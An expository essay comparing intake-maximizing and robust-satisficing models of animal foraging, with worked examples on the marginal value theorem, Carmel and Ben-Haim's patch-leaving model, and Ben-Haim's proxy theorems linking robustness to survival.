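# Do robust satisficers outperform maximizers? Arguments from foraging and evolution

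## Foraging, survival thresholds and what "doing better" means

Foraging theory is the branch of behavioral ecology that uses mathematical models to predict what animals eat, where they search for food, and when they leave one place for another. It dates from the 1960s, and most of its early models describe an animal that gets as much energy as it can for the time it spends. Some biologists and decision theorists think this is the wrong standard for an animal that knows little about its surroundings and dies if it runs short of food. They think it does better by making as sure as it can of getting enough, even if that means passing up a larger expected meal. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "better" means, and writers on foraging use the word in at least three ways.

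### How a foraging model works

Stephens (1990) explains in *Foraging Theory* that a modeler has to make three kinds of assumption, about decisions, currency and constraints. The decision is what the animal controls, such as which prey to attack or how long to stay in one patch of food. The currency is the quantity the modeler takes the animal to be maximizing. Constraints are the limits on what the animal can do. In the basic models, for instance, an animal cannot search for a new patch while it feeds in the old one, and it already knows how rich each type of patch is and how often it will come across one.

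The currency stands in for fitness, an organism's expected contribution to later generations through survival and reproduction. Modelers use a stand-in because they can't measure fitness over an afternoon's feeding. *Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977) reviewed the first decade of this work and found that it assumed that an animal's fitness depends on how efficiently it forages, usually in terms of energy, and that natural selection has produced animals that forage so as to maximize that fitness. The standard currency is the long-run average rate of net energy intake, which is joules gained minus joules spent, divided by total foraging time. An animal that maximizes this rate, or that picks the option with the highest expected energy gain, is an intake maximizer.

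The assumption about selection is that animals whose habits brought in more of the currency left more descendants, so those habits spread. The animals need not have calculated anything. When a prediction fails, biologists rarely give up on selection. They conclude that they had the wrong currency or left out a constraint, and Pyke and colleagues already expected the simple models to need much modification wherever the currency was more complicated than energy. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, call such repairs ad hoc and take the need for them as a reason to try a different paradigm. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since a new currency usually brings new predictions that can also fail, but a modeler who changes the currency after every bad result does little to test the theory.

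### The marginal value theorem

Food often comes in patches, such as a bush of berries or a branch with insects on it. As an animal feeds, the patch empties and the gains slow. The animal wastes time on what little is left if it stays too long, and spends too much time traveling if it leaves too soon. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem (MVT), an animal maximizing its long-run rate of intake leaves a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

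Suppose that every patch yields 10 joules in the first minute, 8 in the second, then 6, 4 and 2, and that travel takes time but no energy. The overall rate is the total gain divided by the sum of the time in the patch and the travel time.

| Minutes in patch | Gain in the last minute (J) | Total gain (J) | Overall rate with 4-minute journeys (J/min) | Overall rate with 2-minute journeys (J/min) |
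|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 3.43 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 3.50 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 3.33 | 4.29 |

With four-minute journeys, the best stay is four minutes. The fourth minute brings 4 joules, more than the animal's overall average of 3.5 joules a minute. A fifth would bring only 2, so the animal should leave even though food remains. (If the patch ran down smoothly instead of minute by minute, the rate of gain in the patch would exactly equal the overall average at the moment of leaving.) With two-minute journeys, the average rises to 4.8, which is more than the fourth minute brings, so the animal should leave after three minutes, again with food still in the patch.

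The theorem's most successful prediction is that foragers stay longer in a patch when the journey between patches is longer. Stephens found that this held practically everywhere biologists had looked. Exact predictions did much worse. In a tabulation of 125 studies of patch choice and prey choice, Stephens and John Krebs counted only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies did not try to test exact numbers. When stays in patches differ from the prediction, they are usually longer. The travel-time trend is also weak evidence that foragers maximize their rate of food intake, because Stephens concedes that many models that put some value on getting more food in less time would fit it. He stopped insisting on rate maximizing and retreated to the milder claim that foragers put some value on getting more food in less time.

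He also warns against reading the theorem as an instruction to the animal. It is a condition on rates, and any leaving rule that meets it will do. In the habitat with four-minute journeys, an animal that left every patch after four minutes by an internal clock would satisfy the theorem without measuring any rates. The clock would fail in a habitat that mixed rich and poor patches, because the theorem requires the animal to leave each type at the same rate of gain, and so to stay longer in the rich ones.

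### Satisficing

The main alternative to maximizing comes from the study of human decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economists assumed people had unrealistic abilities. A classically rational agent must assign a value to every possible outcome, rank them all consistently, and know which outcome will follow from each action, or at least how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler process in which the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an "aspiration level". When options turn up one at a time, the agent takes the first satisfactory one. For example, a man selling his house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to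 find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon called this satisficing in a second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he replaced the house seller with an imaginary animal whose only goal is to eat. The animal can store only a limited amount of energy, needs a minimum to survive, and rests once it has had enough. Simon wrote that such an animal has "neither the senses nor the wits to discover an 'optimal' path" (quoted in Hochberg, *Satisficing*, 2017).

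This creature survives only if it finds its next meal before its reserves run out. If each hour of wandering brings a one-in-ten chance of finding food, and a full stomach lasts 25 hours, it starves before the next meal about 7% of the time. With reserves for 50 hours, the figure drops to about 0.5%. The creature has no need to compare one source of food with another, and a heap larger than it can store is worth no more to it than one that just fills it. An animal's survival threshold is the least energy it must gain in a period to stay alive, and much of the later argument depends on this threshold.

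Satisficing and maximizing are harder to tell apart than this suggests, as Simon showed in an appendix on the house. Suppose that the seller has three days, that each day brings one offer of $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000 with equal probability, and that he must accept whatever he is offered on the last day. Waiting for the last day is then worth $16,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything less. By the same reasoning, his acceptance price on the first day should be about $16,667. This seller is maximizing the expected sale price, though he would look like a satisficer to a neighbor because he takes the first offer that meets his acceptance price for that day. Simon pointed out that setting these prices requires virtually complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as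 offers come in.

An example from the evolutionary biologist Hochberg is similarly ambiguous. His satisficing predator chases only enough of the easier prey to meet its basic needs, which leaves time for other useful tasks. A defender of optimizing would reply that if those tasks raise the predator's fitness, a fitness maximizer would also stop there.

### Knightian uncertainty and robust satisficing

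In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the odds, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where the decision maker cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes. A bird that has visited a feeder a thousand times and found seed on one visit in three faces something like risk. A bird newly arrived in an unfamiliar wood is closer to Knightian uncertainty, because it may be able to guess from experience elsewhere how much food is there, but it has no idea how wrong the guess is.

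People seem to dislike staking much on such guesses. In a footnote, Simon describes what he admits was a casual experiment. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They balked and tried to invent options that depended less on the event.

Robust satisficing turns that reluctance into a rule. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed it as part of what he calls info-gap decision theory, which combines Simon's minimal requirement with Knight's uncertainty. The decision maker starts with a best estimate of what each option will yield and a requirement that the yield has to meet, but assigns no probabilities. For each option, they then work out how large the error in the estimate could be with the option still guaranteed to meet the requirement. That largest error is the option's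 robustness, and the robust satisficer chooses the most robust option.

An ordinary satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold, while a robust satisficer maximizes robustness, meaning how wrong its estimates can be before the option falls short. Carmel and Ben-Haim describe the animal's problem as a trade-off between energy and robustness, and they apply this to the decision to leave a patch. They therefore object to maximizing intake based on doubtful estimates more than to maximizing as such. The disagreement is also narrower than the labels suggest, because maximizing estimated intake and maximizing robustness often lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices only when the option with the higher estimated yield has the smaller margin for error.

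### Quantity, procedure and selection

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three questions about the same animal: what quantity its behavior maximizes, if any; what procedure it uses to choose; and what natural selection retains.

Simon later separated quantity from procedure by distinguishing substantive from procedural rationality. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals within the limits that conditions impose, however the agent arrived at it. *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) similarly distinguishes mechanistic explanations, which trace internal causes, from purposive ones, which identify the problem that a behavior solves, as a nest solves the problem of sheltering eggs. The man with the house follows a satisficing procedure, but his behavior maximizes expected price. In the simulations of *Trust your gut* (2018),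 foragers that responded only to their own energy reserves did almost as well as foragers that used Bayes's theorem to estimate how much food was available. So finding that starlings follow a crude rule would not by itself refute the claim that they maximize intake or nearly do so. A perfect fit to the marginal value theorem would also not show that they measure rates.

Hochberg points out that evolution tends to favor fitter variants over less fit ones, and that "survival of the fittest" misleads people into thinking evolution optimizes everything it acts on. Carmel and Ben-Haim regard the search for comparative advantage as itself a satisficing strategy, because an organism only has to beat its competitors. They suggest that biological systems may evolve by balancing performance against robustness.

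That step is weak because a process that only keeps the better of two variants can, over enough generations, bring a population close to the best attainable design. How close it gets depends on which variants arise and how long the environment stays stable. And even if animals only had to be "good enough" to survive selection, the survivors might be maximizers, just as students who aim for full marks can pass a lenient exam.

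### Three measures of success

Whether one forager outperforms another can depend on whether we measure mean intake, the probability of survival or the number of descendants in the long run.

Suppose a small bird needs 30 kilojoules before dark to survive the night. One feeding site always gives it 35. Another gives 80 on seven days out of ten and 10 on the other three, a mean of 59. The second site's mean is much higher, but a bird that feeds there has a 30% chance of dying each night and less than a 3% chance of lasting ten nights. Models based only on average intake leave out this risk. Stephens describes two options that both average 10 joules a minute, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and the other of 1,000. A rate maximizer has no reason to prefer either, yet in experiments animals show consistent preferences between options that differ only in variability.

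The bird's predicament counts against maximizing intake, but it does not by itself support robust satisficing. A bird that knew the odds, and so faced no Knightian uncertainty, would also choose the steady site if it maximized its chance of survival.

Survival, in turn, is an imperfect guide to how many descendants an animal leaves. An animal that always just meets its survival threshold but never has energy to spare for breeding leaves none. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) describes a subtler case, in which animals nest either in a valley, where the young thrive in sunny seasons and drown in rainy ones, or on a plateau, where the reverse holds. Three seasons in four are sunny. Always nesting in the valley gives each offspring its best chance of survival, but the first rainy season wipes out every lineage that does so, because the rain falls on all its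 members at once. The lineage that grows fastest nests in the valley three times in four and on the plateau otherwise. Likewise, a forager that takes in less food on average but survives more often than its competitors could still have fewer descendants in the long run.

### The three positions

Carmel and Ben-Haim hold that animals under severe uncertainty choose whatever most reliably meets their survival threshold, and that this reliability has fitness value. Biologists in the optimizing tradition reply that animals maximize survival or reproduction, and that food intake was only a convenient proxy for these. A third view is that selection has given animals rules of thumb, which work well in the environments where they evolved but can fail elsewhere. A biologist can hold both this view and the optimizing one, because rules of thumb describe how animals choose and the optimizing view concerns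 what quantity they maximize.

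## The case for robust satisficing: a model of when to leave a food patch

Carmel and Ben-Haim built their model partly to answer an old complaint that satisficing can't be tested, because almost any behavior is consistent with an animal accepting whatever is good enough. They took a decision that the marginal value theorem already covers, whether to leave a patch of food, and worked out when a robust satisficer would decide differently from an intake maximizer.

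### The choice and the requirement

An animal is feeding in one patch and has t minutes of foraging left. It can spend them all where it is, or go to another patch and spend them there. The current patch yields g0 joules a minute and other patches yield g1 on average. The journey costs c joules, and it is so short compared with t that the model ignores the time it takes. The total gain, G, is then:

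- staying: G = g0·t
- moving: G = g1·t − c

An intake maximizer moves whenever g1·t − c is larger than g0·t, which is Carmel and Ben-Haim's version of the MVT. This rule simplifies the theorem by assuming that travel uses energy instead of time and that patches never deplete.

The robust satisficer needs G to reach its survival threshold, G_min, and chooses the option that leaves more room for error.

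### From estimates to robustness

The animal has to rely on estimates of g0 and g1, and it doesn't know how wrong either one is. Its estimate for the current patch is the rate at which it is feeding now, but the food may run out or competitors may arrive. Its estimate for other patches comes from its own experience and from evolution, and future conditions may differ from those that shaped the estimate.

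Carmel and Ben-Haim represent this ignorance with a family of sets. For any number α, the set contains every pair of rates in which each rate is within a fraction α of its estimate. Suppose the estimates are 10 joules a minute for the current patch and 12 for the others. At α = 0.1, the current patch may yield anything from 9 to 11 and the others anything from 10.8 to 13.2. At α = 0.5, the ranges widen to 5–15 and 6–18. Each set contains all the smaller ones, and there is no largest set, because the animal can't put a limit on its own error. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, uses the same construction for uncertain quantities of any kind, including probability distributions. An option's robustness is the largest α at which it is still sure to meet the requirement.

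For the forager this takes two lines of algebra. Only shortfalls can hurt it, so the worst case for a given α is that rates are lower than estimated by that fraction. Staying then yields (1 − α)·g0·t, and moving yields (1 − α)·g1·t − c. Setting each equal to G_min and solving for α gives:

- robustness of staying = 1 − G_min / (g0·t)
- robustness of moving = 1 − (G_min + c) / (g1·t)

Here g0 and g1 are the estimates. If an option's estimated gain is below G_min, its robustness is zero. Otherwise, robustness falls linearly as the animal's energy requirement rises, and it reaches zero when the requirement equals the estimated gain.

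Carmel and Ben-Haim conclude from this that a strategy of maximal intake has zero robustness and may endanger the animal. This is misleading, because the zero applies to an animal that must get the full estimated maximum, not to one that merely picks the option with the highest estimate. An intake maximizer that needs 300 joules to survive still survives if it expects 1,100 and gets 900. A fair comparison holds the maximizer and the robust satisficer to the same G_min. The maximizer's choice then usually has some robustness too, often exactly as much as the robust satisficer's because they make the same choice.

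### A worked example

Suppose the current patch yields an estimated 10 joules a minute and other patches 12, the journey uses 100 joules, and 100 minutes remain. Staying should bring in 1,000 joules and moving 1,100, so an intake maximizer moves. The robust satisficer's choice depends on how much it needs.

| Energy needed, G_min (J) | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving | More robust choice |
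|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Stay |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Stay |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 700 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Move |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 | Move |

To end up with 300 joules, the animal needs 3 joules a minute if it stays and 4 if it moves, because it has to make up for the energy lost on the journey. The current patch can fall 70% short of its estimate of 10 before it yields only 3, whereas the other patch can fall only 67% short of its estimate of 12 before it yields 4, so staying has the larger margin. To end up with 700 joules, the animal needs 7 a minute if it stays, which is 30% below the estimate, or 8 if it moves, which is 33% below, so moving has the larger margin.

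The two options are equally robust when G_min/g0 equals (G_min + c)/g1. The time remaining cancels out, and rearranging gives

G_min = c·g0 / (g1 − g0),

which here is 100 × 10 / 2, or 500 joules. An animal that needs less than this should stay, and one that needs more should move.

The choice switches because the benefit of moving depends on how plentiful food is. If both rates were half their estimates, the patches would yield 5 and 6 joules a minute, and the extra joule a minute over 100 minutes would only replace the energy used on the journey. Moving is better than staying only if food is more plentiful than that. An animal with modest needs can survive when food is much scarcer, and the journey would then waste energy, so it stays. An animal with large needs survives only if food is fairly plentiful, when moving is better, so it leaves. Many people would probably guess the opposite,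 that a hungry animal stays with the food in front of it.

### When the two rules disagree

Carmel and Ben-Haim sort the possibilities into four cases. In these examples, the current patch yields 10 joules a minute and the journey uses 100 joules.

| Case | Situation | Illustration | Intake maximizer | Robust satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The current patch is richer | g1 = 8, t = 100, G_min = 300 | Stay | Stay |
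| B | Other patches are richer, but too little time remains to repay the journey | g1 = 12, t = 40, G_min = 300 | Stay | Stay |
| C | Other patches are richer, time is ample, and the animal needs little | g1 = 12, t = 100, G_min = 300 | Move | Stay |
| D | Other patches are richer, time is ample, and the animal needs a lot | g1 = 12, t = 100, G_min = 700 | Move | Move |

The time needed to repay the journey is c/(g1 − g0), which is 50 minutes when the other patches yield 12. The table leaves out animals that need more than the estimated gain from either option. For them, both robustness values are zero, so the model gives no basis for choosing. This is awkward because the choice matters a great deal to an animal that expects to fall short.

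Only case C can distinguish the two theories. In this case, the current patch looks poorer than the average elsewhere, more than c/(g1 − g0) minutes remain, and the animal needs less than c·g0/(g1 − g0) joules. Carmel and Ben-Haim would reject their own model if animals in this situation left when the MVT predicts, or sooner. They would reject the MVT and keep their model if animals stayed longer than the MVT predicts only when all three conditions held. They suspect that the three conditions often hold together in nature, and they read most of the 26 published studies they surveyed as favoring their model, though they could not measure how much energy the animals needed.

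The word "only" makes this a demanding test, because animals that stay too long should also leave on time once they need more energy. An experiment could vary the requirement, for example by changing how much food the animals get outside the trials, and see whether the overstaying stops. It could also vary the energy used on the journey. The crossing point is proportional to that energy, so halving it in the example would lower the crossing point from 500 joules to 250, and an animal that needed 300 would switch from staying to moving.

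### Where the preference for staying comes from

In Carmel and Ben-Haim's model, the animal's preference for staying comes entirely from the loss involved in travelling, which the animal knows exactly and which stays the same however bad the feeding turns out to be. Distrust of unfamiliar patches plays no part. The model applies the same fractional error to both patches, so the animal is no surer of the food in front of it than of food it has never seen. If travelling involves no loss, the crossing point falls to zero and the patch with the higher estimate is always the more robust choice.

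In a simple choice between options with unequal errors, Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, calculates robustness as the estimated value minus the requirement, divided by the size of the likely error. Under this formula, the robust choice can differ from the one with the highest estimate only if the option with the higher estimate has the lower ratio of estimate to error. If the animal moves, it expects to eat 1,200 joules but use 100 on the journey, so the estimated value of moving is 1,100. The error still applies to the full 1,200, which makes the ratio 0.92. For staying, the estimate and the error are both 1,000, so the ratio is 1.

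Carmel and Ben-Haim mention that one could instead assume less uncertainty about the current patch than about the unvisited one. Suppose the error here is half as large as the error elsewhere, so that when the estimate for other patches could be 40% out, the estimate for this one could be only 20% out. On a scale that measures errors by those in the other patches, the robustness of staying doubles:

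| Energy needed (J) | Staying, equal errors | Staying, current patch better known | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 700 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The 1.40 still means the current patch can fall 70% short. The animal that needs 700 joules now stays too. The crossing point rises from 500 joules to about 929, and it would be about 857 even if the journey involved no energy loss. With this change, the model does describe a preference for the familiar, which is much stronger than the original preference for avoiding the energy loss of travel.

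The opposite assumption is just as easy to defend in some cases. An animal that has lived in a habitat for years may know the average patch well but know little about how long the food will last in the bush it has just landed on. Suppose its error for the current patch is twice its error elsewhere. When it needs 300 joules, staying has a robustness of 0.35 and moving 0.67, and moving is more robust at every requirement the animal can expect to meet. Carmel and Ben-Haim give good reasons for doubting both estimates but none for doubting them equally. Equal doubt is a reasonable default, but a biologist who was free to choose the relative errors after watching the animal could explain either staying or leaving, so a proper test needs independent evidence of what the animal knows about each patch.

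### The time remaining

For the animal that needs 300 joules, staying is more robust than moving by about 3.3 divided by the minutes remaining. With 100 minutes left, staying can tolerate an error 3.3 percentage points larger than moving can. With 1,000 minutes left, staying can tolerate an error of 97.0% and moving 96.7%, but the estimated intake that the animal gives up by staying has grown from 100 joules to 1,900.

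The robust satisficer stays anyway, because the crossing point doesn't depend on time and the animal puts no value on energy beyond its requirement. This is the least plausible part of the model. Carmel and Ben-Haim describe foraging as a trade-off between energy and robustness, but the rule behind their predictions gives all the weight to robustness. It is hard to see how natural selection would favor an animal that can survive a 97.0% error instead of a 96.7% one, when the animal could put another 1,900 joules to use.

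The problem arises partly because the requirement stays fixed while the foraging period grows tenfold, although an animal that has to last longer generally needs more food. If it needs 3 joules for every minute remaining, its requirement passes 500 joules at about 167 minutes, and with more time than that it should move. It would then overstay only when it had between 50 and 167 minutes left. Carmel and Ben-Haim's condition that much time must remain would still be necessary, but their prediction would fail if too much time remained.

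The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* overstayed on average in all conditions. The optimal visit was 89 seconds for short journeys and 147 seconds for long ones. But their early visits were close to the optimum or shorter, and they overstayed more as the session went on. This fits poorly with the idea that animals overstay because they have plenty of time left. It doesn't refute the model, since a rat that has already eaten needs less from the rest of the session, and needing less favors staying.

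### What happens when the patch runs down

The MVT is a theory about patches that empty. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) points out that a patch has a best leaving time only if the gains from it slow down at some stage. In Carmel and Ben-Haim's model the rates are constant, so the animal should leave either at once or never. If only the time left changes, an animal in case C stays until fewer than 50 minutes remain, and after that an intake maximizer would stay too. Taken literally, then, the model predicts that the animal never leaves, whereas the biologists were trying to explain why it leaves late.

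One could let g0 fall as the animal eats and repeat the comparison every minute. With 100 minutes remaining and 300 joules needed, the maximizer would leave when the current rate dropped below 11 joules a minute, and the robust satisficer would leave later, when it dropped below 9. But each comparison assumes that the current rate would last for the rest of the session, even though the animal leaves because the rate is falling.

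The earlier MVT example provides a better check. Its patches yielded 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 joules in successive minutes, and the best stay was four minutes when journeys took four minutes but no energy. Suppose the animal's estimates of all these yields could be wrong by the same fraction. The most robust stay is then the one with the highest estimated rate of intake. That is again four minutes, whatever the survival threshold, so robust satisficing and the MVT give the same answer.

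The maximizer and the robust satisficer can leave at different times if each journey also uses energy, say 8 joules. The maximizer still leaves after four minutes, when its net intake averages 2.5 joules a minute, compared with 2.44 if it stays for a fifth. The robust satisficer also leaves after four minutes if it needs more than about 1.33 joules a minute to survive. If it needs less, it stays for the fifth minute, because longer visits mean fewer journeys, and the energy used on journeys matters more if food turns out to be scarce. So the model predicts overstaying even when patches deplete, but this prediction still depends on the energy used in travel.

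Other models predict the same pattern for different reasons. Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, simulated a forager that keeps a running average of its intake and gathers noisy evidence about a patch that empties as it feeds. They represented satisficing by making extra food less valuable to the forager as its average intake rose. The forager overstayed when food was plentiful and left close to the time the MVT predicts when food was scarce. In Carmel and Ben-Haim's model, animals with energy to spare also overstay, so observing this in well-fed animals would not distinguish the two explanations. An experiment might distinguish them by replacing the journey with a delay in which the animal waits and uses no more energy than it does while feeding. With equal fractional errors, a robust satisficer should then leave on time, while Davidson and El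 Hady's forager should still stay too long when food is plentiful.

### Measuring errors from an estimate

Some critics object to the way info-gap theory measures robustness. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies it as a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin model, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, and argues that it is inherently local because it works outward from a single estimate. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* argues instead that info-gap differs from worst-case planning because a planner doesn't need to know the worst case. Both are partly right, since the calculation does take the worst case within each set, but the animal never has to decide in advance how large a set to guard against.

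The charge that the method is local is the more damaging one for a theory about severe uncertainty. Suppose a bird that needs 300 joules has just arrived in a new wood but still uses estimates from its old one, 10 joules a minute for its current patch and 12 for the next. Staying is the more robust choice, with a robustness of 0.70 against 0.67 for moving. If the true rates are 2 and 12, the bird gets 200 joules by staying and starves, though moving would have brought it 1,100. The robustness figures were correct, but they don't measure how likely an 80% error in the current patch's rate is for a bird in a strange wood.

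## The claim that robust satisficers survive more often

A wide margin for error helps an animal only if it makes death less likely. Carmel and Ben-Haim thought it would, and wrote that robustness has fitness value. Ben-Haim later proved that in some cases the more robust choice is also more likely to keep the animal alive, and concluded that robust satisficers will tend to win out in evolution. The proof works for a simple forager with one uncertain food source, but the conclusion about evolution is much broader.

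### Why robustness might have fitness value

Carmel and Ben-Haim give their argument in three lines:

1. An animal needs enough energy to survive.
2. When it selects a patch, a more reliable supply of enough energy is preferable to a less reliable one.
3. The optimal strategy is therefore to make getting enough as reliable as possible.

They apply this to every kind of optimizing, including maximizing average intake using a full probability distribution, because the animal may also be wrong about the distribution, especially about rare and extreme outcomes.

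The second line is true if the patches are otherwise equal, but the third drops that condition. A patch that is slightly less reliable but twice as rich may be the better choice for an animal that can use the extra food to produce more offspring.

"Reliable" also has two meanings here. The second line is plausible because a reliable supply probably won't fail, but in the patch-leaving model, reliability means robustness. An animal that maximizes robustness minimizes its risk of running short only if the more robust patch is also the one more likely to provide enough.

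In the blog post *(Even) God is a Satisficer* (2011), Ben-Haim argues from behavior instead. Evolution selects traits that improve the chance of survival, and animals seem to have evolved to satisfice when they forage, so satisficing seems to be "a better bet than maximizing". This argument depends entirely on the patch-leaving evidence, which Ben-Haim himself calls tentative. It would also be circular to infer that satisficing is advantageous because animals do it, and then cite that advantage as evidence that they do it.

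### A known site and a better-looking one

Ben-Haim (2014), in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, tried to connect robustness with survival by looking for conditions under which the more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. His 2011 working paper, a longer version of the work, includes a simpler forager than the one in the patch-leaving model.

The animal has a time T left before nightfall and needs at least G_c calories to survive the night. It is feeding at a site that yields g0 calories an hour, a rate that it knows exactly and that will not change. Another site looks better, with an estimated rate of g1, but the estimate has a likely error of about s and could be further out than that. The animal spends a time t at the known site and the rest of the day at the other. Travel takes no time or energy, so its total intake is

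G = t·g0 + (T − t)·g1.

A plan's robustness is again its estimated intake minus the requirement, divided by the likely error, which here is (T − t)·s. The second site can fall short of its estimate by that many likely errors before the animal starves.

Ben-Haim sets T = 1, g0 = 1, estimated g1 = 1.1 and s = 0.1, and compares spending 0.4 of the day at the known site with spending 0.1 there. Suppose the animal needs 0.9 to survive. If it stays for 0.4 of the day, it has to find 0.5 in the remaining 0.6, so the second site must yield at least 0.833. If it stays for 0.1, it has to find 0.8 in the remaining 0.9, so the second site must yield at least 0.889. The longer stay has a lower estimated intake, 1.06 against 1.09, but a higher robustness, 2.67 against 2.11.

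The animal survives with the long stay at every yield where it would survive with the short one, and also at yields between 0.833 and 0.889. The long stay is therefore at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution over yields. The two plans tie only if the yield is never between those figures.

How much this matters depends on the distribution. If the second site's yield varied normally from day to day, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the animal would have about a 0.4% chance of dying each night with the long stay and 1.7% with the short one. If the days were independent, its chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 68% with the long stay and 17% with the short one.

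The ranking reverses when the animal needs 1.05, because the known site can't supply that much in a day. The second site must yield at least 1.083 after the long stay but only 1.056 after the short one. The table adds three plans to Ben-Haim's two.

| Time at known site | Estimated intake | Yield needed from second site if G_c = 0.9 | Robustness | Yield needed from second site if G_c = 1.05 | Robustness |
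|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.900 | 2.00 | 1.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.889 | 2.11 | 1.056 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.833 | 2.67 | 1.083 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0 | 11 | 1.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | None | Unlimited | Can't survive | 0 |

Neither of Ben-Haim's plans is the best available. If G_c is no more than T·g0, an animal that spends the whole day at the known site is certain to survive. If G_c is more than T·g0, its chances are best if it leaves at once, because each hour at the known site raises the yield it needs from the other. So the animal only has to work out whether it can get enough where it is by nightfall, which Simon's imaginary animal could do. It can ignore the estimate for the second site and the likely error in it, and it doesn't need to calculate robustness.

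The row for 0.9 shows a weakness in the robustness measure. An animal that needs 0.9 has secured it after nine-tenths of the day and can spend the last tenth at the better-looking site without risk of falling short, since a site's yield can't be negative. Staying all day still has the higher robustness, but only because the formula allows for negative yields.

The model also commits the animal to a plan in advance. A real bird could try the second site early in the day and come back if it was poor, and it should do so if, as in the model, travel is free and it has a tenth of the day to spare. Ben-Haim warns that the example is much simpler than real foraging.

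In the patch-leaving model, the animal preferred to stay because travel used energy. In the survival model, travel uses no energy, and the animal stays because it knows what the first site will yield. That reason is closer to most people's idea of caution, so the survival model is the better argument for playing safe under uncertainty.

### When robustness tracks the chance of survival

Ben-Haim calls his results proxy theorems because, under their conditions, robustness can stand in for a probability that the animal doesn't know. The survival model meets the simplest set of conditions. Intake depends on a single uncertain number, the second site's yield, and a higher yield is always better. The choice of plan doesn't affect how likely each yield is, or the range of yields the animal considers possible at each level of error. Each plan then has one cut-off, and the plan with the lower cut-off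 is both more robust and at least as likely to succeed.

When the choice affects the uncertainty, however, robustness and probability rank the options the same way only if the animal's picture of its possible errors is what Ben-Haim calls coherent with the real probabilities. The picture can be crude, but it must not mislead the animal about which option is safer. In one of his examples, losses become more tightly concentrated near zero as the agent raises some setting, but the agent believes they become more spread out. The agent's robustness ranking is then backwards, unless raising the setting also sufficiently reduces the harm done by each loss.

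An animal that doesn't know the probabilities can't check whether its picture is coherent. Ben-Haim answers that animals with coherent pictures survive more often, so trial and error will favor them even if they don't know their pictures are coherent. That could well happen where conditions recur often enough. But selection then has to supply the information about probabilities that the animal lacks, and it is least likely to do so in new or rapidly changing surroundings, where Knightian uncertainty is greatest.

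The patch-leaving model has two uncertain yields, one for each patch, so the simplest theorem doesn't cover it. Each option, staying or moving, succeeds if the fractional shortfall in the chosen patch is no larger than that option's robustness. If the two shortfalls have the same probability distribution, the option with the higher robustness is at least as likely to succeed, whether or not the patches tend to fail together. Another of Ben-Haim's theorems covers this case, since dividing each error by its estimate puts both patches on the same scale.

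If the distributions differ, the result can fail. In the earlier example, the animal needed 300 joules, and staying had a robustness of 0.70 while moving had 0.67. Suppose there is a 10% chance that competitors will arrive and take 80% of the food in the current patch, but only a 2% chance of this in the other patch, and that the estimates are otherwise right. Staying is more robust, but it succeeds 90% of the time, while moving succeeds 98% of the time. The animal may not know these probabilities, but the argument for robustness still depends on them.

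Even when the distributions match, the advantage may be tiny. This animal would survive by staying but die by moving only if the shortfall is between 67% and 70%. As the time remaining increases, that range narrows and the animal gives up more expected intake by staying. The theorems show which choice makes survival more likely but not by how much, and both matter to an animal that can use spare energy.

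### The step to evolution

In the working paper, Ben-Haim writes that robust satisficers "will tend to dominate in competitive evolution". He also writes that the paper "does not deal with evolutionary processes per se", and that robust satisficing "may lead to evolutionary success" when a proxy theorem holds. His mathematics supports only the more cautious claim. The survival model follows one animal until nightfall and doesn't include births, inheritance, rivals or the growth of lineages over many generations.

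Counting births as well as survival can change which strategy does better. Suppose a bird that needs 0.9 is about to breed, and the number of eggs it lays is proportional to whatever it eats beyond that. It has 0.1 to spare if it stays all day and about 0.2 on average if it leaves at once, though leaving carries a 2.3% chance of dying if yields follow the normal curve above. The bird that leaves would lay about twice as many eggs. A bird with many breeding seasons ahead might do better to stay, but we would have to model those seasons to find out.

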